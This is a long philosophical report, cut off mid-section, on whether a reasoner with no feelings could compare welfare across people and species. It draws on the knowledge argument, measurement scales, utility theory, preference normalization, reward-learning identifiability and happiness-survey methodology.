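# Welfare comparisons and moral weights without first-person experience

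## The question, and what it means to measure welfare

Welfare is how well or badly a life, or a moment of it, goes for the individual living it. An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement that one individual is better off than another, or gains more than another from some change. Doctors make such comparisons when they decide whose pain to treat first, and governments do when they divide a budget. Most people base these comparisons on their own experience. Someone who has had toothache, for example, has some idea of how it feels to somebody else.

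A reasoner that had never felt anything would lack that starting point. It could interview people about their lives, watch what animals approach and avoid, and read all of physiology and psychology, but it would have no experience of pain, pleasure, colour or boredom to draw on. This report calls it the unfeeling evaluator. Michael St. Jules (2024) considers a reasoner in this position in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, an essay on weighing the interests of humans against those of other animals. Replying to a critic, he argues that it would have to build its concept of suffering from observations of humans, chickens and others, and that it could still base an ethics on that concept.

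What could a reasoner without first-person experience work out about how well off others are? It might learn only who is better off than whom, or also by how much, or even how well off each is in absolute terms. It would also need a way to act when its evidence runs out, for example when the same money could help people or hens. If it copes well, that may bear on the view that value rests on experience. That view conflates the claim that suffering is bad because of how it feels with the claim that only someone who has felt it can know how bad it is. A competent evaluator that feels nothing would count against the second claim but could leave the first unaffected.

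### Knowing about a feeling without having it

The evaluator lacks phenomenal consciousness, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes as experience, the subjective aspect of the mind. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being.

The usual example of knowing all about an experience without having had it is a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a television that is also black and white. She learns every physical fact about how people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including what causes them to say that the sky is blue. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and first sees colour. He held that the same argument works for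 bodily sensations, where the physical facts leave out "the hurtfulness of pains". In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), he explained that part of what she learns is about other people, because she realises how impoverished her conception of their mental life had been all along.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the doctrine that all facts are physical facts. He later became a physicalist, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* counts more than a thousand published papers on the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* separates a weaker version of the argument, on which Mary lacks some kind of knowledge, from a stronger one, on which there are non-physical facts that she does not know. The case of the unfeeling evaluator needs only the weaker version, and most people seem to accept something like it. In a survey that Gregory, Hendrickx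 and Turner published in 2022, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

The kind of knowledge Mary lacks matters more. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains only abilities when she first sees red, such as the ability to imagine and recognise it. If they are right, an evaluator that has never felt pain lacks a skill but may know every fact about how bad a pain is. If Jackson was right in 1982, the evaluator is missing a fact, but how much a pain hurts could be part of that fact or part of what Mary could already learn by reading. Some of it seems learnable by reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Mary's physical knowledge includes the results of experiments on perception, provided they can be stated without words for how things feel. So she can know that people place orange nearer to red than to green.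 Janet Levin objects that people learn a colour's similarities to other colours by being shown it. The reply on behalf of Lewis is that they do, but that they can also get the same information in other ways. If that is true of colours, it might also be true of how pains rank and how far apart they are.

Mary has far more experience to draw on than the evaluator she stands in for, though. She sees black and white, and presumably she has been thirsty, bored and hurt. Someone who lacks one kind of feeling can often imagine it from similar ones. The encyclopedia retells a case of Earl Conee's in which a woman, Martha, has never seen cherry red but has seen burgundy and fire red. Told that cherry red is midway between them, she can picture it. A person who has never felt physical pain may be able to imagine it from fear, nausea or grief, though surely less exactly, but the unfeeling evaluator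 has no similar feelings to start from.

An older thought experiment comes closer to the evaluator's position. In 1925 C. D. Broad described a "mathematical archangel" who perceives the structure of every atom. Broad said the archangel could predict each change in the nose and nerves of a person sniffing ammonia, but could not know that the person would smell anything, let alone that particular smell, unless he had smelled it himself or someone had told him about it. The last exception matters a lot here because the evaluator interviews people, who tell it about their experiences.

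Feeling something briefly would not give the evaluator the knowledge of feelings that everyone else has. Martine Nida-Rümelin varied Jackson's story with Marianna, who leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a place full of arbitrarily coloured things, such as abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but no sky. Marianna now knows what blue looks like, but she still cannot tell which of four coloured slides matches what other people see when they look at the sky. Similarly, an evaluator that was made to feel pain for one minute would still have to find out whether anybody's stubbed toe feels like that.

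### Kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the dispute was about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed defining it as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and then asking what kind of scale the rule produces. He identified the kind of scale by how far one can change the numbers and still use them for everything they were used for before.

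An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it measures. Someone who can tell only which of two baths is hotter has an ordinal scale of temperature. Any other numbers that keep the same order would work equally well.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by one constant and adding another, so both the unit (the size of one step) and the zero point are conventions. Ratios of temperatures therefore change with the scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C; the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale.

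Length has a ratio scale because zero means no length and only the unit is a matter of convention. A two-metre plank is therefore twice as long as a one-metre plank in inches too. Temperature also has a ratio scale when measured from absolute zero. Stevens called this probable in 1946, and his 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists the Kelvin scale among the ratio scales.

Suppose Ana's welfare rises from 1 to 4 and Ben's from 6 to 8, and assume for now that both are measured on the same scale.

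| Type of common scale | A permitted change | The figures afterwards | What one can say either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Square every number | Ana 1 to 16, Ben 36 to 64 | Ben is better off than Ana, before and after |
| Interval | Double, then add 10 | Ana 12 to 18, Ben 22 to 26 | Also: Ana gains one and a half times as much as Ben |
| Ratio | Double | Ana 2 to 8, Ben 12 to 16 | Also: Ben began six times as well off as Ana |

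An ordinal scale only ranks welfare levels, so squaring positive scores loses no information. If Ana rises from 1 to 4 and Ben from 6 to 8, Ana gains 3 and Ben gains 2. After squaring, Ana gains 15 and Ben gains 28. We therefore can't tell from a ranking of levels alone which of them gained more.

An interval scale of welfare is enough to support the claim that one pain is ten times worse than another, although the claim seems to need a ratio scale. Stevens points out that calendar dates form an interval scale, while periods of time form a ratio scale. A fortnight is twice as long as a week on any calendar, even though no date is twice another. Likewise, if a broken arm takes someone ten times as far below their painless condition as a stubbed toe does, an interval scale can record that. The zero point of welfare, the level at which things are neither good nor bad for someone, matters for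 other questions, such as whether a caged hen's life is worth living at all. Stevens remarks that psychologists seldom need a true zero because the attributes they measure are usually well above it. We can't assume the same of welfare, since a life can presumably go badly enough to fall below zero.

The assumption that one scale holds both people was doing most of the work in that table. Ask Ana and Ben separately to put numbers on their own states, and each of them produces a scale with a unit of its own. Divide all of Ben's figures by ten and he goes from 0.6 to 0.8. The new figures carry exactly the same information about Ben as the old ones, and now he is worse off than Ana throughout. Multiply them by ten instead and his gain of 20 swamps her gain of 3. So even two flawless ratio scales settle very little between two people until something fixes the exchange rate. (They do settle one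 thing. If Ana is above zero and Ben below it, and zero means neutral for both, no choice of units will reverse that.)

The British committee's own test case, the sone scale of loudness, had this gap. The scale, which Stevens helped to devise, assigns numbers to loudness from listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another. A deaf experimenter could have built it, because the ratios come from the listeners. That is encouraging for an evaluator without feelings, but these judgements do not by themselves establish that a given tone sounds as loud to one listener as to another.

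### Ratios, absolute amounts and moral weights

Someone who says they know how bad a broken arm is might mean that, for them, it is ten times worse than a stubbed toe. They might instead mean that theirs was about as bad as yours, or that they know from having had one how bad it feels, without comparing it to anything. People shift between these meanings, and notation helps to keep them separate.

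We can measure each being's states against a standard state of its own, such as a stubbed toe. The welfare of being *i* in state *s* is then *k*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ(*s*), where *k*ᵢ is the welfare of the standard state for that being and *r*ᵢ(*s*) is the welfare of *s* as a multiple of *k*ᵢ.

- In a ratio between two states of one being, *k*ᵢ cancels out. Evidence about that being alone could be enough.
- A ratio between two beings in their standard states is *k*ᵢ/*k*ⱼ. No amount of evidence about the *r*'s supplies it.
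- An absolute amount would be *k*ᵢ itself. Multiply every being's *k* by a thousand and every ratio, within beings and between them, stays as it was.

It is disputable whether anything remains to be known after the last item. One of St. Jules's critics imagines a robot that has learned the correct ratios but still does not know how bad anything is in absolute terms. The critic thinks rival theories of welfare do no better.

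Decisions mostly call for a moral weight, the number by which one multiplies a being's measured welfare when comparing it with that of others. Moral weights apply to moral patients, beings whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. St. Jules gives an example in which chickens have 0.5% of the weight of humans. At that weight, other things equal, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens does more good than one that helps 1,000 people, while a grant that helps 100,000 chickens does less. Much of the literature works with welfare ranges, where a being's range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, writes that some sense of these relative capacities is critical for setting priorities between species, but that the capacities are for the most part deeply uncertain. Under that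 uncertainty, the choice of whose welfare serves as the unit can even change which option comes out better, a difficulty known as the two envelopes problem.

A moral weight can combine two judgements in one number. A low weight for hens may reflect the belief that hens feel less, or the moral view that a hen's suffering counts for less than a person's even when the two are equally intense. Evidence could change the belief, but someone who holds the moral view could accept all the evidence and keep the same weight. St. Jules thinks that much of what passes for moral uncertainty about animals is really factual uncertainty, because people value their own experiences directly and then ask how far other animals have anything like them. The unfeeling evaluator has no experiences to value directly, so it cannot simply use that argument.

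### What the evaluator is trying to measure

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and what the evaluator should look for depends on which account is right. Hedonists hold that only pleasure makes a life go better and only displeasure makes it go worse. Objective-list accounts hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Desire accounts identify welfare with getting what one wants.

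Hedonism puts the evaluator in the hardest position, since the quantity it needs is the strength of feelings, and it has only their causes and effects to go by. An objective list is kinder. Whether someone has friends is a question for an interview or a week of watching, and the evaluator's own lack of friends hardly matters, though it would still need to know how much a friendship is worth against, say, an education. (If the list includes pleasure, as it well may, the hedonist's problem returns for that entry.)

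Desire accounts fall somewhere between, depending on what a desire is. It could be a felt pull, like hunger, which the evaluator has never had. It could also be a judgement that one thing is better than another, which people can put into words, or a disposition to choose. Choice is the easiest of these to observe, and it has long appealed to people who want to measure welfare without having to know what anyone feels or thinks. According to *Theory of Measurement*, Jeremy Bentham tried in 1789 to provide a theory for measuring utility, and in the following century there was an effort to show that much of economic theory needs only the order of people's preferences.

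## What choices and preferences reveal about welfare

Even if a desire account of welfare is right, a complete record of someone's choices between guaranteed outcomes would give the unfeeling evaluator only a ranking of those outcomes by that person's welfare. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more than a ranking by having people choose between gambles.

### From gambles to a scale

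Suppose Ana would rather spend her holiday by the sea than in the mountains, and would rather go to the mountains than stay at home. We give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. To find the utility of the mountains, we offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that sends her to the sea with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. When *p* is 0.99 she takes the gamble, and when it is 0.01 she takes the mountains. Somewhere in between, she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at 0.7, the mountains have a utility of 0.7.

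This works for everything Ana ranks between home and the sea, provided that her preferences meet four conditions. She can rank any two options (completeness), and her ranking never goes in a circle (transitivity). If she ranks an option between two others, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between that option and a gamble on the other two (continuity). And her preference or indifference between two options stays the same when each is a prize in an otherwise identical gamble (independence).

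Independence lets us use the numbers for gambles. Ana treats the mountains as equivalent to a 0.7 chance of the sea, so a coin toss between the mountains and home is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the sea. We can convert any gamble into a chance of the sea in this way, and she prefers whichever gamble has the greater chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, which we get by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

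We chose the 0 and the 1, though. We could have put home at 20 and the sea at 120, and the mountains would then be at 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. We can replace Ana's utilities *u* with *a* × *u* + *b*, for any positive *a*, and she will still prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. No other change works, because once we have picked two of the numbers, her choices determine the rest. So utility has an interval scale, like Celsius. On any version of the scale, the gain in utility from home to the mountains is 7/3 of the gain from the mountains to the sea.

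Reading that 7/3 as a ratio of gains in welfare requires a further assumption, Bernoulli's hypothesis. Ana may have stopped at 0.7 because the mountains are nearly as good for her as the sea, or because she dislikes taking risks. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested the hypothesis. We can grant it here, since the main difficulty remains even if it is true.

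### Whose gain is larger

We can interview Ben the same way and build a scale for him, again choosing its zero and unit freely. Suppose the evaluator has to choose one of three options for Ana and Ben together, and wants the one with the highest total.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum with equal units | Sum with Ben's scale × 10 | Sum with Ana's scale × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **10** |
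| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | **10** | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.9 | **1.4** | 9.5 | 5.9 |

With equal units, Z wins. If we multiply Ben's scale by ten, Y wins, and if we multiply Ana's by ten instead, X wins. Neither change affects what Ana or Ben would choose for themselves. Ana still prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and is still indifferent between Z and an even chance of X and Y. Ben still treats Z as equivalent to a 90% chance of Y and a 10% chance of X. So the evaluator could test their choices forever without learning which of the last three columns to use.

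Lionel Robbins held that there is no way to compare the satisfactions of two people. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, when he founded social choice theory on the premise that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Neither was writing about a reasoner without feelings, and a human economist with the same records would be equally unable to make the comparison. The evaluator's lack of experience is therefore no handicap here.

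The evaluator may not need an exact exchange rate. If one unit of Ben's is worth *k* units of Ana's, the three sums are 1, *k* and 0.5 + 0.9*k*, and Z has the largest sum whenever *k* is between 5/9 and 5. So the evaluator could misjudge *k* several-fold and still choose correctly. But it needs some reason to think that *k* lies in that range, and the choices don't provide one.

Greaves and Lederman argue that using money as the common unit of welfare, by comparing how much people would pay for the same thing, assumes that an extra dollar adds the same welfare to everyone's life however rich they are. They find this highly implausible. In their example, Donald gives $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides a child with a mosquito net. He gives because he loses far less welfare than the child can expect to gain. They take it as given that some comparisons of this sort are true,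 so someone who thinks that welfare is preference satisfaction has to explain what makes them true.

### Giving everyone the same range or variance

The zero-one rule, an old proposal, puts the bottom of each person's ranking at 0 and the top at 1. If X, Y and Z are the only options, Ana's and Ben's numbers already follow this rule, and Z wins. But suppose Ben can imagine a life that nobody can offer him, and it is ten times as far above X for him as Y is. That life now gets the 1, so Y drops to 0.1 for him and Z to 0.09. The sums become 1 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.59 for Z, so X, Ben's lowest-ranked option, wins because he can imagine a life he can't have.

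We could avoid this by counting only the options available in each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against this approach in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They work mainly with rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people. Rescaling for each decision can lead us to pick A over B, B over C and C over A. It also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake in every decision, so if Ana stood to lose a finger and Ben a biscuit, the two losses would count the same.

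Most defenders of the zero-one rule argue that it is fair. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues instead that preference theorists are committed to it whether or not it is fair. Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so Jill can't have less than Ira. Anyone who insists that she is worse off must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable she is. Hausman also imagines that Jill's preferences change until they match Ira's, while her own welfare, considered apart from anyone else's, stays the same. If she had been worse off than Ira at the bottom before the change, her welfare would have had to both change and stay the same, which is a contradiction.

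The argument applies only to people whose preferences fit a utility scale with a top and a bottom. If people merely rank their options, Hausman thinks we can compare only those at the very top or very bottom of their rankings. He doesn't recommend the zero-one rule. He accepts that, under the rule, people who can imagine great bliss are worse off, other things equal, and that people at the same point in their rankings often don't seem equally well off. He concludes that welfare isn't preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman hasn't shown that the zero-one rule is the only possible one.

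The main question is whether there is more to a preference than its place on a person's own scale. If desires also have strengths, then when Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their scales, Jill's unmet desires may be much stronger than Ira's, and she could be worse off. Hausman would presumably say that this is no longer the theory he was attacking.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one participant objected that the zero-one rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences. That reply is harder to make about hens. The rule can't help an evaluator find out how a hen's welfare range compares with a person's, because it sets the two equal in advance.

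Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale each party's utilities so that they all have the same variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, so it depends on all the options, not only the best and worst. They judge such rules by "equal say", the idea that no party should get more influence than another merely because of how we wrote down its scale. They make this idea precise in two ways, and equal variance is the only rule that follows from both under assumptions they consider reasonable.

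If we count X, Y and Z equally, equal variance makes one unit of Ben's worth about 0.91 of Ana's. To show that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness, Sen suggested another rule, which gives each person's worst option 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. Under that rule, Ben's unit is worth about 0.79 of Ana's. Z wins under both rules, but the choice of rule would change the result in closer cases. To use equal variance, we also have to decide how much each option counts, because adding ten near-copies of Z would change both people's variances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the probabilities that a decision-maker assigns to them before having any evidence. These probabilities may also differ between people, so we have to choose one set for everyone before we can compare them.

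An evaluator without feelings can apply any of these rules, since they need only arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give three possible reasons for using them, without choosing one. The first is that people's ranges (or variances) really are equal. The second is that they differ but should be equalised anyway, so that a "utility monster" with enormously strong preferences doesn't always get its way. The third is that there is no fact about how people compare, and they need a common scale just to reach an agreement. Only the first would be a discovery about welfare, and choices can't support it, because people would choose in the same way if it were false. (Hausman's argument would support it, but only for someone who accepts the theory he rejects.) Equal say seems a sensible way to divide a budget among people who disagree, but it's a poor way to find out who is suffering more.

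### Preferring to be someone else

Ana's ranking can't be compared with Ben's because it covers only her own holidays. In 1953 John Harsanyi proposed using preferences that range over different people's lives. Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena may also prefer being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish, or the reverse. Philosophers call this an extended preference. It puts both people's lives in a single ranking, which shows who is better off. If we also offer gambles between such lives, we get a single utility scale for both people.

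It's not obvious that Makena can sensibly prefer being herself with meat to being Laurence with fish, because she can't be Laurence. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, builds on Harsanyi's idea but treats Makena's attitude as a judgement that she is better off with meat than Laurence is with fish. Greaves and Lederman think this abandons the project of basing comparisons on preferences, because a judgement isn't a preference. They also think it is unnecessary. They use John Perry's example of a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but hasn't realised that it is himself. He lacks a belief about who he is, and people can also have preferences about who they are. Makena can have such a preference while knowing that she is Makena, just as someone who knows they will stay ill can prefer to be well.

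It would not matter whose extended preferences count if, as Harsanyi thought, everyone's were the same. He argued that if one person would rather have an adventurous life and another a quiet one, something in their genes or upbringing caused the difference, and we can add those causes to the description of each life. *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) rejects this argument because, as Broome says elsewhere, it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values understanding and Neil values high pay. Olga would rather be an academic who cares about academic work than a banker who cares about money, even when the banker's life includes the upbringing that made him care about money. Neil prefers the opposite. Their own upbringings still affect how each of them judges the two complete packages.

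Greaves and Lederman argue that this disagreement leads to trouble whichever way the theory goes. Suppose that Olga and Neil would each rather live in world W than in world Z, as far as their own lives are concerned. Suppose also that everybody, including both of them, would rather be Olga in Z than Neil in W, and rather be Neil in Z than Olga in W. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also respect preferences that everyone shares, we get:

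Olga in W > Olga in Z > Neil in W > Neil in Z > Olga in W

This is a circle, so it can't be an ordering of who is better off. The theory could avoid the circle by requiring everybody to accept Neil's preferences about Neil's life. But Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if she were to have them. That doesn't seem irrational, at least if rationality means only being consistent and well informed.

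One could impose a stronger requirement, that whenever one life is at least as good as another, every rational person at least weakly prefers it. Then if two rational people have opposite strict preferences between two lives, neither life is better and they aren't equally good either. In a population the size of a country, there will nearly always be two such people. A single rational person who preferred less education would be enough to rule out the claim that more education makes a life better.

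Another option is to require that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, so that all rational people agree. But those facts were supposed to come from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of arithmetic. This version is consistent, but I think it gives the evaluator no way to find out what the facts about welfare are.

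Hausman's objection is simpler, and I find it at least as convincing. Someone may want to be Jill because she is noble, while thinking that Ira is better off. If they instead want to be Ira because they think he is better off, they have already compared the two people's welfare, so the comparison can't be based on the preference.

This is also the first method for which the evaluator's lack of feelings matters. Greaves and Lederman accept that a well-informed extended preference takes empathy, meaning the ability to imagine another person's life well enough to grasp it. The evaluator can't imagine a life from the inside. It could rely on other people's imaginations by asking many of them which lives they would rather have, although people are unlikely to be very good at imagining life as a hen. If they all agreed, the evaluator would have discovered a shared ranking. When they disagree, as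 Olga and Neil do, it has to choose a rule for combining their answers, which again involves some stipulation and raises difficulties related to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

### Working out goals from behaviour

We have assumed so far that the evaluator can at least infer a person's own ranking from their choices. Machine learning researchers have studied this step as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer someone's reward function, the numbers that represent what they are trying to get, from their actions.

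In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that many reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For several kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations, they worked out which changes to the rewards leave the data unchanged, then asked whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the intended use. That seems the right question for the evaluator too. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten makes no difference to someone who only wants to help Ana, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between X, Y and Z.

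If people may be irrational, far more reward functions fit their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from those rewards, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

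Suppose Ben always orders the chocolate cake. He may like it and be good at getting what he likes. He may hate it and reliably pick whatever he hates most. Or he may have no preferences about food and order cake anyway. Watching him in more restaurants won't tell us which explanation is true, because we can extend each one to match whatever he orders there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule out the perverse one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. If we take a sensible account of Ben, reverse the sign of all his rewards and have the planner reverse them back, the program is barely any longer. The account on which he wants to do whatever he does is about as short as any account can be.

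A sensible account of a real person would be longer, they argue, because it has to include all of their biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture with informal support, and all of the results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. But the sign reversal is enough to cause trouble, because an evaluator that got Ben's sign wrong would harm him while trying to help, whereas one that got his unit wrong would help him too much or too little.

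In practice people rarely make that mistake with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that they can't have learned these just by observing behaviour. Perhaps people get some of these assumptions from their own feelings, but the evaluator could still adopt them as premises without having feelings itself, much as one can use a dictionary for a language one doesn't speak. However, people don't entirely agree on these assumptions. Judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their judgements after hearing an argument.

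### What preference theorists can reply

Preference theorists can reply with Weintraub's argument that if a theory of welfare must deliver acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible theories fail too. A hedonist also needs to know whether Ana's pleasure is greater than Ben's. Greaves and Lederman suggest that hedonists could appeal to similar brain states. That appeal assumes that similar minds feel alike, a premise central to Harsanyi's own work.

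Economists sometimes say they use preference satisfaction only as an indicator of welfare and never meant to equate the two. Hausman answers that preference satisfaction is too hard to measure to be a good indicator, and that economists who use it as one would have to explain what it indicates.

Greaves and Lederman reject extended preferences but think preference theorists have two better options. One uses the structure of each person's own ranking, for example by counting places from the bottom. From worst to best, Ana ranks the options Y, Z, X and Ben ranks them X, Z, Y. Each option's places add up to 4, so the method finds a tie, because it ignores that Z is nearly as good for Ben as Y. Hausman objects more generally that there is no right way to count. We can split one holiday into a hundred slightly different ones, and once we include gambles there are infinitely many options above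 and below anything in the middle.

The other option is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. This would give preference theorists the exchange rate they need, and it would explain how Jill's bottom could be lower than Ira's. I think it's their best reply. A desire could have a certain strength even if the evaluator had never felt it, although whether a desire that nobody feels matters at all is another question. But choices won't reveal how strong each desire is, since both children take the scoop. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choice behaviour isn't enough for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

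The comparison could also be rough. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, sets out a mathematical model in which some comparisons between people have an answer and others don't. A rough comparison might be enough for Ana and Ben. If the evaluator could establish only that Ben's unit is worth between one and four of Ana's, it should still choose Z.

Any such bounds would have to come from evidence other than choices. Broome thinks the failure of extended preferences refutes ordinalism, the view that all information about people's welfare comes from their preferences. Someone can reject ordinalism and still hold that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, if they accept other evidence of how strong the preferences are. For instance, they could ask the two children how badly they want the ice cream, or watch how the children react when neither gets any.

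## What reports of feeling reveal about welfare

Suppose we ask the two children how badly they want the ice cream, and one says 9 out of 10 while the other says 6. The first child may want it more, or she may give most things a 9.

Economists long distrusted such answers. Their interest began to return in the 1970s, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, and governments and international organisations now collect these numbers on a large scale.

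### Feelings and reporting habits

A rating depends on how a person feels and on how that person turns feelings into numbers. Researchers call the second part a reporting function. The simplest kind is a straight line:

report = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × feeling

Here *a*ᵢ moves all of person *i*'s answers up or down, and *b*ᵢ is how many points the answer changes per unit of feeling. The formula assumes a common scale of feeling, although nobody can read it directly.

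If Ana and Ben both say 7, there are several possibilities.

- They have the same habit but slightly different feelings, such as 6.6 and 7.4, which both round to 7.
- They have the same feeling, 7, but different habits. Ana reports her feelings as they are, while Ben has *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5. Their answers happen to agree at 7 and would differ anywhere else.
- They differ in both. Ben adds two points to everything, so his 7 comes from a feeling of 5.

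When several patients rate how they feel as 7, the evaluator hears the same number from each, and so does a nurse who has had half the illnesses on her ward. She may remember how she felt when she last said 7, but that memory only tells her how she uses the scale.

Several answers from one person are more useful. Say Ben rates his comfort at 4 before treatment, 5 after one pill and 7 after a second. If his reporting function is a straight line and stays the same, the second pill helped him twice as much as the first, whatever his *a* and *b* are. So his ratings, like his choices between gambles, give an interval scale with his own unit. To compare his gains with Ana's, the evaluator needs to know how their *b*'s compare, and to compare how they feel at a given moment, it also needs their *a*'s.

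Comparing averages seems to solve the problem that people rate their feelings differently. If those differences are random, and people in one town don't tend to give higher numbers for the same feeling than people in another, the differences should largely cancel in a big enough sample.

### Comparing the average happiness of two groups

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue against comparing averages at all, even if everyone has the same reporting function. Surveys often ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. These answers form only an ordinal scale, and numbers from 0 to 10 may also be only ordinal, although they look more informative.

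In this example, everyone in one group reports 5, while half of the other group report 3 and half report 8.

| | Average report | Average after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 5 | 5 | **1.61** |
| Half report 3, half report 8 | **5.5** | 1.59 |

Taking logarithms, like squaring, is permitted on an ordinal scale but changes the relative size of the steps. The people at 8 are originally 3 points above the first group and the people at 3 are 2 points below it, but after taking logarithms these gaps become 0.47 and 0.51. Which group is happier on average therefore depends on how much more feeling a step near the bottom of the scale represents than a step near the top.

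Some comparisons hold under any order-preserving change. If the second group were half 5s and half 8s, nobody in it would be below anybody in the first, so no such change could put the first group ahead. More generally, no such change can reverse the order of the averages if one group has at least as large a share of its members at or above every level of feeling as the other has. Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for establishing this.

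Researchers usually assume a shape for the feelings behind the answers, most often a bell curve for each group. Even then, which group has the higher average can depend on the scale, unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. For example, a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1 is ahead of a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Replacing every feeling *h* by e^*h* keeps everyone in the same order, but each group's mean becomes e raised to the old mean plus half the variance. That is e^1.1, or about 3.00, for the first group and e^1.22, or about 3.39, for the second. The second group is now ahead because stretching the top of the scale favours the group with more people far from the middle.

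Bond and Lang applied this reasoning to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the comparison of happiness between countries. Each finding depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of happiness. For example, an American programme helped families move out of poor neighbourhoods, and Bond and Lang found that whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness has a normal or a lognormal distribution.

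The mathematics is right, so replies have concentrated on how far real rating scales depart from equal intervals. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close ratings come to an interval scale, because a small departure may make no practical difference. A logarithm is a large departure, since it makes the step from 1 to 2 as big as the step from 5 to 10. If we take square roots instead in the example above, the second group stays ahead, by 2.28 to 2.24.

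*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people's use of response scales departed only mildly from a straight line. It then recalculates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being, allowing for departures of that size. The direction of an association with well-being hardly ever changed, but the relative sizes of effects often did. An evaluator with these data could be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less confident that it is three times as bad as divorce. This is a serious limitation for dividing a budget, which requires such ratios.

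### Ratings and later actions

One way to test whether ratings of feelings are more than an ordering is to look at what people do afterwards. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of randomly chosen people, with roughly 700,000 observations. The surveys covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*. Kaiser and Oswald compared a person's answer to a single question with what they call "get-me-out-of-here" actions, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and also looked at hospital visits.

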